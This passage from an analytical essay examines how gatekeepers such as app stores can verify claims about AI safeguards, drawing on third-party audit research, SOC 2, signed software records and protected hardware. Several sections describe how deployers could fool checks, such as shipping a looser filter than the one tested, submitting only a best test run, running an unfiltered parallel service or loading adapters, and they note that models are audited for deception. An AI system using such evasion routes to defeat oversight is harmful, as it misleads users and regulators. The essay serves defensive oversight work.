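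Wright and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy: covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. That would remove most of the discretion, and an inspector could often tell from the vendor's manual whether a tool was covered. But it would also require audits from employers whose recruiters barely look at the score, and remove one reason for employers to rely on it less. That incentive seems to have had some effect. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had avoided them too.

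Neither change would recover missing demographic data, stop an auditor from choosing flattering records, or require an employer to replace a tool that has a ratio of 0.75. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio to address the last problem. But a minimum would give employers with poor results another reason to claim that the law doesn't apply to them, so the city would need to start checking those claims before setting one.

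## What happens when the deployer hires the auditor

Employers in New York choose and pay the auditors who test their hiring tools, and Microsoft accepts security reports from auditors that developers hire. Both arrangements depend on a hired auditor's report being better evidence than the deployer's own statement. Auditors have skills and a reputation to protect. But an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and a company with something to hide can look for an auditor who won't find it. Most research on how much these problems matter comes from outside AI.

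### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence is a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends the readings to the state regulator, which can close a plant or cut off its electricity.

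As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to have science and engineering degrees and to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. As with the vetting of defence assessors, the entry rules covered auditors' qualifications but not the accuracy of their work. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

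Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the regulator changed the arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
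- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the college staff repeated measurements at a sample of those plants too.

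For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the college staff reported 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut that to roughly 5%.

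If auditors always passed readings that really were within the limit, a pass at plants that hired their own auditors raised the probability of compliance from 56%, the share of readings that truly complied, to 66%. Under the new system, a pass raised it from 61% to 92%. A pass from an auditor chosen by the plant was therefore only weak evidence. It multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.5, compared with about 7 under the new system and 1.1 for the ticked box in the photo store example.

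Some plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those in the comparison group, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so these plants had the most reason to cut pollution once audits were honest. The size of the average fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

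### Which part of the reform worked

Because the four parts came as a package, the experiment can't show what any one of them would have achieved alone. The best separate evidence is for the accuracy bonuses, which started a year after the rest. When they began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But something else could have changed at the same time and caused the rise.

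The evidence for the repeat measurements is more tentative. Auditors with a recently rechecked client reported more accurately at plants outside the new system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

Recruiting better auditors doesn't explain the results. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and those 15 reported more violations when the plant wasn't paying them.

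There is no separate evidence for random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when someone repeats a few of the auditors' readings. If the fee doesn't cover the work, a randomly assigned auditor will still skip it. If nobody checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. A gatekeeper that copied only the central payment would therefore have little reason to expect the same improvement.

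The reform also relied on measurements that someone else could repeat. A gatekeeper can repeat an auditor's test of whether the photo app refuses forbidden edits, but would have much more trouble repeating an auditor's judgement that a company takes safety seriously.

### Who inspects the factory

Who pays seems to matter less in ordinary commercial inspections, though the evidence is weaker. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at almost 6,000 factories that supply multinational companies. The inspectors, who all worked for one large auditing firm, reported an average of 6.5 violations per visit.

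When the factory or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the inspection, inspectors reported 8% fewer violations. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the same factory before, possibly because returning inspectors look at the same things again or grow friendly with the managers. Teams reported about 2% more violations for each extra course their best-trained member had taken. Teams of men and women reported 7% more than all-male teams. Unannounced visits turned up slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

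These estimates compare visits to the same factory, so they don't simply reflect worse factories getting stricter inspectors. But Short and colleagues had no repeat measurements like Gujarat's, so they couldn't count violations that every inspector missed. They cite a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some trapped behind locked emergency exits. A count of violations gives a locked exit the same weight as a missing form, so an 8% difference could be trivial or could include hazards that kill workers.

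A gatekeeper that can't pay auditors itself could still rotate them and require them to be trained. For the photo app, auditors would need to know how people get past image filters, as well as how to read a policy.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

When companies can choose whether to be certified, a certificate can be worse than no evidence. In the 2000s, websites could pay TRUSTe, a certification company, up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked the sealed sites against data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this.

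| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones do. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.45, so seeing the seal should have cut a visitor's odds that the site was trustworthy by more than half. This made the seal worse evidence than the photo store's ticked box, which didn't make the store's claim less likely to be true.

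Economists call it *adverse selection* when an offer attracts mostly the people its maker least wants, as when bad drivers are the most eager to buy generous car insurance. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that sends junk mail to large numbers of people may gain a lot. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' accounts of themselves, so the junk mail site could get its seal about as easily as the shop could. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

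TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting those findings. Suppose 100 sites apply, 17 of them untrustworthy, and the certifier turns away 12 of the 17. Five of the 88 certified sites are then untrustworthy, or 5.7%, which is still more than twice the rate among sites that never applied.

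A better defence is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe hadn't promised. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or stop it from bundling advertising software with its downloads, so some of the 50 sites may have kept every promise they made. But a visitor who saw the word "trust" on a registration page was unlikely to know what those promises covered.

Edelman attributes the better record of BBBOnLine, a rival scheme linked to the Better Business Bureau, to closer scrutiny of applicants, but three bad sites are too few to support much of a conclusion. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine turned negative, although that too could be chance. The scheme was also slow, and it later stopped accepting applicants.

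Making an audit compulsory should prevent adverse selection, because good companies have to be audited too. It doesn't make the auditors stricter, as Gujarat's compulsory audits showed, and it doesn't guarantee that everyone takes part. About three in ten plants in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit in a given year, often on the grounds that they weren't eligible.

### SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

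Business software's version of the seal is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, and it lists the auditor's tests and results. The company being examined hires and pays the auditor. Like Microsoft's questionnaire, a clean report might not cover the pay agent's salary safeguard.

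Customers are supposed to keep audits rigorous by reading the reports and rejecting weak ones. According to Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing*, hardly any of them do, since a full report can run to 80 pages. That is an unmeasured impression, but Gujarat's regulator behaved similarly, giving audits only a cursory look because it thought they were inaccurate. If customers only want to see the badge, a company has little reason to pay for a careful auditor.

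In March 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, of exploiting this. Delve sold software that promised to get companies through audits in days, when the process normally takes six to twelve months. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company invented evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, leaving the audit firms to "rubber stamp" the reports. The accusation relied on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical and contained the same typing error. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a vendor's blog post, reports that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a Type II report.

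Delve denies the allegations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Accounts also differ on whether the AI company Lovable was a customer. Inc. named it among clients who were leaving, while Infinity Compliance reported that Lovable said it wasn't a client.

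The headlines about Delve overstate what has been established. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treated the claims as unproven. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, hadn't verified them but thought them specific enough to take seriously. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and a class action followed, but neither shows that any particular report was false.

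Much of the repeated wording could come from templates, since two companies that both encrypt their data may well get the same paragraph about it. The more serious allegation is that someone wrote test results before anyone ran the tests, which templates can't explain. A gatekeeper that accepts SOC 2 reports could investigate this without waiting for a court. It could pick ten reports and ask the auditor for the dated records behind one test in each, which an auditor who did the work could produce in an afternoon.

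Gatekeepers and customers have a selfish reason to do so. IANS warns that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

### Levels of assurance for AI audits

For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (lead author Miles Brundage) offers the most detailed proposal. It concerns companies that build *frontier* models, meaning general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels so that an audit's readers know how much the auditor took on trust.

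| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment, and practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months; deeper access to systems, internal records and staff | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
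| 3 | Several years; full access | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several independent teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even by a well-funded company | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, the authors thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be possible by mid-2026 and the top two levels in 2027 at the earliest. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Some of the authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain business if companies followed the advice.

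A level 1 auditor takes the company's statements "largely at face value". The auditor does run some tests, but the audit is still partly a self-attestation under an outsider's name. At level 2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. That second check would matter more than almost anything else for the photo app, because its maker could have the filter tested at the strictest setting and sell the app with a looser one.

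The rules on payment also get stricter as the levels rise, but only level 3 and above require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. The two lower levels rely on safeguards such as disclosing conflicts of interest and making auditors wait before taking a job with a client. Gujarat had similar rules, and they didn't keep its auditors honest. The paper acknowledges the danger and calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying, such as insurers, regulators' funds or a levy on the industry, but it doesn't choose one.

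Insurers are an attractive choice to hire the auditor because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But this applies only to losses they have agreed to cover. If a woman can't successfully sue the maker of the app her classmate used to create a fake nude of her, her loss costs the insurer nothing, and the auditor it hires has no financial reason to look for that kind of harm.

### What present AI audits leave out

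At the end of 2025, most outside testers had the same access to a model as any paying customer, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Companies that shared more usually did so under confidential, individually negotiated contracts that often limited what the tester could publish. Testers also relied on the companies' goodwill for access to the next model. This dependence gives even an unpaid tester a reason to be lenient, so changing who pays wouldn't remove all of the pressure.

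Auditors mostly looked for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for a tendency to deceive. They spent much less time on whether safeguards work. For example, few examined how a company would notice someone splitting a forbidden task across several accounts. Most audits tested a model at a single point in time, and companies often updated their models without inviting the auditors back. Some companies also described their safeguards too vaguely for anyone to verify them.

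Because of these gaps, a deployer could truthfully advertise that its photo app runs on an "independently audited" model even if the auditor spent three weeks on cyberattacks and never uploaded a photograph. Before giving such an audit any weight, the store would need to know which product the auditor tested, in what configuration, and for which harms.

### What it costs to take the choice away from deployers

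A gatekeeper can choose the auditors without bearing the cost if it charges every deployer a fee and pays the auditors from the pooled fees. This addresses the usual objection to audits run by the gatekeeper, which is that they cost too much. Suppose a store lists 1,000 photo apps and a careful audit of each would cost $2,000.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Number of audits | Total cost | Cost per app |
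|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every deployer hires an auditor | The deployer | 1,000 | $2 million | $2,000 |
| The pool pays for every audit, and a second auditor repeats a fifth | The store | 1,200 | $2.4 million | $2,400 |
| The pool pays for audits of a random fifth of the apps | The store | 200 | $400,000 | $400 |

Copying Gujarat's design raises the audit bill by a fifth, not counting the store's administrative costs. Auditing only a random fifth of the apps costs far less than making every deployer hire an auditor, but it leaves 800 apps unexamined and relies on a penalty to deter their makers from making false claims. If an audit catches nine in ten bad filters, a deployer with a bad one has an 18% chance of being caught. If admission is worth $3,000, the deployer would have to lose more than about $13,700 when caught to make applying with a bad filter unprofitable on average. A store could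 ask for a bond of that size, though some small developers couldn't afford to post it.

Audits that deployers buy for themselves may look cheaper, but partly because the auditors do less. Plants in Gujarat that hired their own auditors paid about $480 on average, roughly half what the central pool paid, and much of the difference was the cost of actually taking the measurements. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant in total, including some of what plants spent on cleaner equipment, and that the benefit from lower pollution was about $7,300.

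The objection is much stronger for frontier audits, because no photo app is worth a $300,000 examination. But many apps rent the same few models, so a store or group of stores could commission one audit of a model's image safeguards and share the result. A $450,000 audit spread over 3,000 apps would cost $150 per app. The store would then only need to check what each developer had changed, starting with the filter setting.

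## What signed software records prove, and how far they carry over to AI safeguards

Programmers face a version of the photo store's problem. They build software from *packages*, ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A package's source code is often public, but the developer usually turns it into a finished file on a computer the registry doesn't control. Someone could add malicious code during that step, and reading the public source wouldn't reveal it.

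Engineers use *signed records*, which are machine-made, cryptographically signed statements about a file or process. Such a record can show which build system made a file and from what source code. A signed record covers one file and can be checked by a computer, whereas the form that American software vendors signed covered a whole company's practices and relied on an executive's word.

### Hashes and signatures

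A *hash* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash when it is calculated with modern methods. Users can therefore confirm that they downloaded the file the developer published by checking its hash against the one the developer published.

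A *digital signature* links a hash to a signer, who keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Software makes the signature with the secret key, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. That person may still have been lying, or may have stolen the key.

Signatures are also useless if nobody can check them. PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older system in which developers manage their own keys. When PyPI (2024) reviewed these signatures, it found many that neither it nor users could verify. PyPI now accepts the newer records that Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes, and rejects any that fail verification on upload.

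### What a record contains and who signs it

These records often follow a format called in-toto. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement contains the name and hash of each file it concerns, the kind of claim it makes, and the content of the claim. For a package, the content might be that GitHub's build service made the file from a certain version of the source code. The format also allows claims about things other than software builds, and in-toto's maintainers have approved standard layouts for several common kinds.

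Sigstore, an open-source signing system, spares developers from guarding a secret key for years. Instead, the build service proves its identity and receives a short-lived certificate. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains that the certificate names the project's source repository and the automated release procedure that requested the signature. The signature also goes into a searchable public log. An attacker who broke into PyPI or a project could still publish a bad file, but the log would make a forged record harder to hide.

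npm introduced records of this kind in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). On PyPI, projects that use the standard GitHub release tool produce them by default, as Sigstore points out, so a record may reflect a default setting more than a developer's concern for security.

### The SLSA levels

A record is only as reliable as the system that makes it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of industry guidelines for grading those systems. The table follows *Build*, SLSA's current description of the levels.

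| Level | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the developer built the file, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version; forging the record is trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build service that makes and signs the record itself | Undetected changes to the file after the build |
| 3 | A build service that also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing keys out of their reach | Most tampering during the build, including by insiders |

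At level 2, users still depend on each developer to keep intruders out of the build. At level 3, they depend mainly on the company that runs the build service. The latest version of the guidelines adds a separate track for how a project reviews changes to its source code. But a project could reach level 3 with a program that steals passwords, if the code that steals them was already in the source.

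### How many packages have records

Adoption figures vary widely because researchers count different things. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of files uploaded that year came with a signed record. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) looked at the latest release of each package in four registries, including npm and PyPI, and found records for only 2.0% to 6.6%. Many of those packages are probably dormant, whereas PyPI's figure gives more weight to active projects because they upload often. Santos-Grueiro sampled only npm packages with at least four releases since April 2024 and found records for 51% of popular packages and 26% of randomly chosen ones.

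A gatekeeper can't treat a missing record as a sign of an attack, because even projects that have adopted records sometimes skip them. Santos-Grueiro found that 19 of the 188 packages whose regular releases had ever carried a record later published a regular release without one.

Solarin and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could do without the developer's word by rebuilding packages from public source code and comparing the results. On npm, their automated system produced a match for about 27% of packages without records and 53% of packages with them, allowing for small differences that don't affect how the code runs. The system did nearly as well on the packages with records when it ignored those records, which explain only 1.5 points of the 26-point gap. Most of the gap comes from the tidier habits of projects that adopt records. In this respect, a signed record is a better signal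 than TRUSTe's privacy seal, which attracted less trustworthy websites.

### Malicious packages with valid records

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular family of web development tools. It took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malicious code then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the names of Mistral AI and UiPath. The attack also hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software.

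The malicious TanStack packages carried valid signed records because the attackers ran their own code inside the project's real release process and used its identity. The records correctly named TanStack's repository, release procedure and build service, and nobody could have told them apart from the records on genuine packages. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these the first malicious npm packages with valid records of this type.

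Some reports said the records met SLSA level 3. SLSA (2026) replied that npm's built-in records reach only level 2, and that the isolation required at level 3 would have blocked this route. That defence is fair, but it does little to help a user whose software had checked for a valid record and found one. The release runs that published the malicious packages had ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes. Ordinary tools for verifying records don't check whether the run failed.

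PyPI had a similar case in 2024 with Ultralytics, a computer vision package. Two malicious versions came through the project's own release process, and attackers uploaded two more with a stolen credential. A check for signed records would probably have passed the versions from the release process but could have flagged the ones uploaded directly. Martin-Jones explains in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the records still helped responders trace what the attackers had done.

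Santos-Grueiro measured how well a check on records works against stolen credentials. The check is an optional setting in pnpm, a tool for installing npm packages, that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release had. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents, and the setting flagged 17. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding a record, because the setting checks that evidence exists but not that it names the right project. It also blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because a maintainer had published one security fix by hand.

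Waiting a day before installing anything new would have kept out 36 of the 41, because other people usually found the malicious code within hours. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) describes another check that doesn't depend on where a package came from. Developers can hold a new npm release for approval before it goes live, and since September they can approve it only after a malware scan finishes. Waiting would help the photo store much less, because nobody scans a newly listed app's filter the way security companies scan new packages.

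### A signed record of a safeguard test

The same format can describe a test of an AI safeguard. Suppose the photo app's maker stops renting its image model and runs an openly available one on its own servers, so it has all the files. The maker sends the store a record that model version 3, with filter version 5, refused 392 of the 400 forbidden edits in test set C on 10 November 2026. The store's pass mark is 390.

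| Part of the record | What it contains | What the store's software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Names and hashes of the model and the filter | Whether they match the files the maker submitted |
| Kind of claim | Image safeguard test | Whether the store accepts this kind of claim |
| Content | Hash of test set C, filter setting, date, 400 attempts and 392 refusals | Whether the store has approved this test set and setting, whether the result is recent enough, and whether it meets the pass mark |
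| Signature and log entry | The signer's identity and the time of signing | Whether the store accepts this signer, and whether anyone has changed the record since |

These checks take almost no effort, so the store can repeat them with every update. Unlike a ticked box, they would catch a maker that tested version 5 of the filter and submitted version 6, or one that reused last year's result.

Who signs the record matters most. If the maker signs it with its own key, every check in the table can succeed even if nobody ran the test. The record is still a self-attestation, but it is more specific and the maker can't later deny having made it, so lying is a little riskier. If a hosted testing service runs the test and signs the result, as a build service does at SLSA level 2, the maker can't invent the result.

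The maker could still run the test repeatedly and submit only the best result. Image models' outputs vary by chance, so an inadequate filter might reach the pass mark on one run in ten. It would then have an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent runs. The store can prevent this by requiring the testing service to log every run publicly.

Even an honest record leaves three important things unproved:

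- **The live service may run something else.** The record covers files with certain hashes, and the store can't see which files the maker's servers have loaded.
- **Some requests may bypass the filter.** The maker might send typed requests through it but not the ready-made templates that users tap.
- **The test set may be poor.** A hash shows which 400 edits the test used. It can't show whether they resemble what users will try, which depends on how the tester chose them, the subject of the next section.

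The maker of an app built on a rented model doesn't have the model's files, so it can't hash them. It can record only the model's name, and the supplier might change what runs under that name. The supplier would have to provide its own signed record.

### Checking the live service with protected hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is part of a computer that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including software the machine's owner controls. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key the owner can't read. Someone elsewhere can then check which program is running without trusting the owner's description.

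*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses signed records from protected hardware to connect a safety test to the service people use. The developer sends its model to the protected environment, and the auditor sends the test program and questions, all in encrypted form. The environment runs the test and signs a record of the result and the hashes of the model, program and questions. This record goes into a public log. When a user sends a request, protected hardware loads the model, continues only if its hash matches the one in the log, and signs a record linking the model, its test result, the request and the answer.

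This goes most of the way to showing that the live model is the one that was tested. It also keeps the model secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the developer. American officials and their AI suppliers have been arguing over both.

Jin and colleagues, whose work on chatbot guardrails came up at the start, address the problem of bypassed filters. They put the filter inside the protected environment, together with a small public program that all requests and answers must pass through. The developer's instructions load afterwards and stay private. Each answer can come with a signed record showing that it went through the filter. The researchers ran 210 simulated attacks that altered the filter's code, the record or the answer, and verification caught all of them.

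The record covers only the answer it comes with, so a dishonest developer could run an unfiltered service alongside the protected one for users who never ask for proof. The photo store could make this difficult by requiring the app to discard any picture that arrives without a valid record. The store can't review the developer's servers, but this rule would be in the code on the user's phone, which the store reviews with every update.

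In the prototype, the protected program sent text to outside companies that ran both the chatbot's model and the Llama Guard filter model, so the record showed which service the program had called but not what that service did. Jin and colleagues also warn that a developer can study a public filter and find ways around it, and say nobody should advertise such a record as proof of safety.

### What protected hardware costs

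The 2025 audit prototype was expensive and slow. It ran on ordinary processors because its protected environment couldn't include the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 *tokens* (fragments of text), about 48 times as much as a GPU without protection. Most of the extra cost came from giving up the GPU, since protection itself multiplied the cost by only 2.2.

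Newer chips remove most of that penalty. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) produced signed records for tests, training and chat sessions on a protected NVIDIA GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much a more recent chip slows down when protected. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells such protection, and they didn't measure the overhead of producing the signed records.

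| Work | What ran under protection | Added cost or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | A small language model on ordinary processors | 2.2 times the cost of the same processors without protection |
| Jin and colleagues | The filter program and chatbot software, but not the models | Responses 25% to 38% slower, plus a tenth of a second for each record |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Large models on a GPU | Under 11% for common tasks, on top of the cost of protection |
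| Asad and Grunseid | Large models on one to eight GPUs | 1% to 3% less output when well configured, 30% to 40% with standard software |

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly steady loss of speed on an older chip, though a larger model reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests than without protection. The gap between 3% and 40% matters for small companies, which are less likely to have an engineer who can tune the system.

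The total may still be modest for a small app. The protected server that Jin and colleagues rented cost 19 cents an hour, 18 times as much as an ordinary one at about one cent. Running it all month would cost about $140 instead of $8. The photo app's maker could afford that more easily than a $2,000 audit of every new version.

Protected hardware has a serious weakness when the deployer being checked owns the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a cheap physical attack that defeated the latest protections from all three major chipmakers and made the machine's signed records worthless. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats their system is designed to withstand. A store should therefore accept records only from machines in a data centre that the deployer doesn't run. The store then has to trust the cloud company and the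 chipmaker, which have much less to gain than the deployer from faking a photo filter.

### Signed models and their add-ons

Signing an AI model's files works much like signing a software package and needs no special hardware. A developer who downloads a signed model can confirm that nobody has altered it since the publisher signed it. The signature doesn't show how the publisher trained the model or what the model will refuse to do.

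A signature on a model also doesn't cover later changes to it. Developers often compress a model to run on cheaper machines, which changes its hash. Schnabl and colleagues compress the model inside the protected environment, which then signs a record linking the copy to the original. But this record doesn't show that the two behave alike. In their tests, the compressed model answered 51% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59% for the full one, though other differences between the set-ups may explain part of the gap.

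Add-ons are a bigger problem for image safeguards. An *adapter* is a small add-on file that changes what a model produces without changing the model's own files. Someone who used an adapter to make Wan produce sexual images could still truthfully present a valid signature for Wan. A useful record must list every file that the service loads, and the store should reject the record if the service loads anything else.

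### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. An AI developer could use one to prove that its secret model earned a certain test score, without anyone having to trust a chipmaker or cloud company.

These proofs were still at the research stage in late 2026. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a way to prove that a model with a particular fingerprint gets a claimed score on a public set of test texts, without revealing the model. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a narrower tool that proves someone calculated a score correctly from a model's answers, without showing the answers. Since it covers only the scoring, a developer could give it answers that the model never produced.

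Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier zero-knowledge method for checking a model's answers as orders of magnitude slower than their own prototype, which was about 100 times slower than a GPU. Even a fast proof of a test result wouldn't show the photo store what the app's servers are running. A store willing to trust a cloud company can already use protected hardware to check the live service as well as the test.

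## Cheap checks that could replace a deployer's word

A gatekeeper can learn a good deal about a safeguard without protected hardware, which takes engineers to set up. For example, an app store employee can install the photo app, pay for a subscription and ask for a forbidden edit. The table lists this check and four others, all of which cost much less than a $2,000 audit. The cost estimates value a tester's or developer's time at $50 an hour.

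| Check | Who does it | Estimated cost | Part of the claim it tests | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short test through an ordinary account | The store | $70 per app | Whether the safeguard is on and stops simple attempts | Too few tries, or a deployer that recognises the tester |
| Random rechecks | The store | $8 per listed app per year | Whether the safeguard survives updates | A small penalty, or a deployer that returns under a new name |
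| Confirmation of filter settings | The model supplier | $10 per app | Whether the supplier's filter is on | An app that also uses another model |
| Public register of claims | Deployers write entries and anyone can challenge them | $55 per app per year | Any part that the entry states precisely | Nobody reads it |
| Rewards and legal protection | Outside researchers | $280 or more per false claim found | Whether the safeguard works against determined people | Researchers ignore obscure apps |

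The $70 check covers an hour of testing, enough for about 30 attempts, and a $20 subscription. By the photo store's earlier calculation, this check is better than taking the deployer's word if a bad app would do more than about $1,000 of damage. Software can do some of the testing cheaply. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of finding one serious failure in a leading chatbot's safeguards at about $58 for one chatbot and $278 for another.

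### Turning a slogan into a testable claim

A tester who reads "we have robust safeguards" doesn't know what to try or what would count as a failure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, explains how to make such claims precise in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It advises developers to turn a rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent that use. Developers should also name the kinds of people they expect to attempt it and state their assumptions. Publishing the ban doesn't show whether the safeguards meet the requirement, so they have to be tested.

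*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how much detail this takes. Its hypothetical developer wants to stop a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts write harmful requests representing what such a person would need. Testers then try to get the requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how many get through for the time spent. The developer also sets a limit on expected harm before it sees the results. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that measurements and limits of this kind allow transparent decisions about releasing a model.

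Both documents are about severe misuse of general-purpose models, but a photo app's maker can use the same ingredients. Its slogan might become:

> Version 4.2 blocks edits that show a real, clothed person nude, in underwear or in swimwear. This covers every feature, subscription and country. When adults without special technical skills try to get round the block, at most 4% of attempts succeed. In a test through ordinary accounts on 10 November 2026, eight of 400 attempts from test set C succeeded. This claim expires on 10 May 2027, or sooner if we change the model or filter. If anyone shows it is false, we will switch off photo editing until we fix the problem.

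The wording settles the dispute between the app stores and the Tech Transparency Project over bikinis, and it covers templates and paid features that a reviewer might miss. Eight of 400 attempts got past the filter, a rate of 2%. A filter with a true failure rate of about 3.6% could do that well by luck, so the company claims 4% to allow for this.

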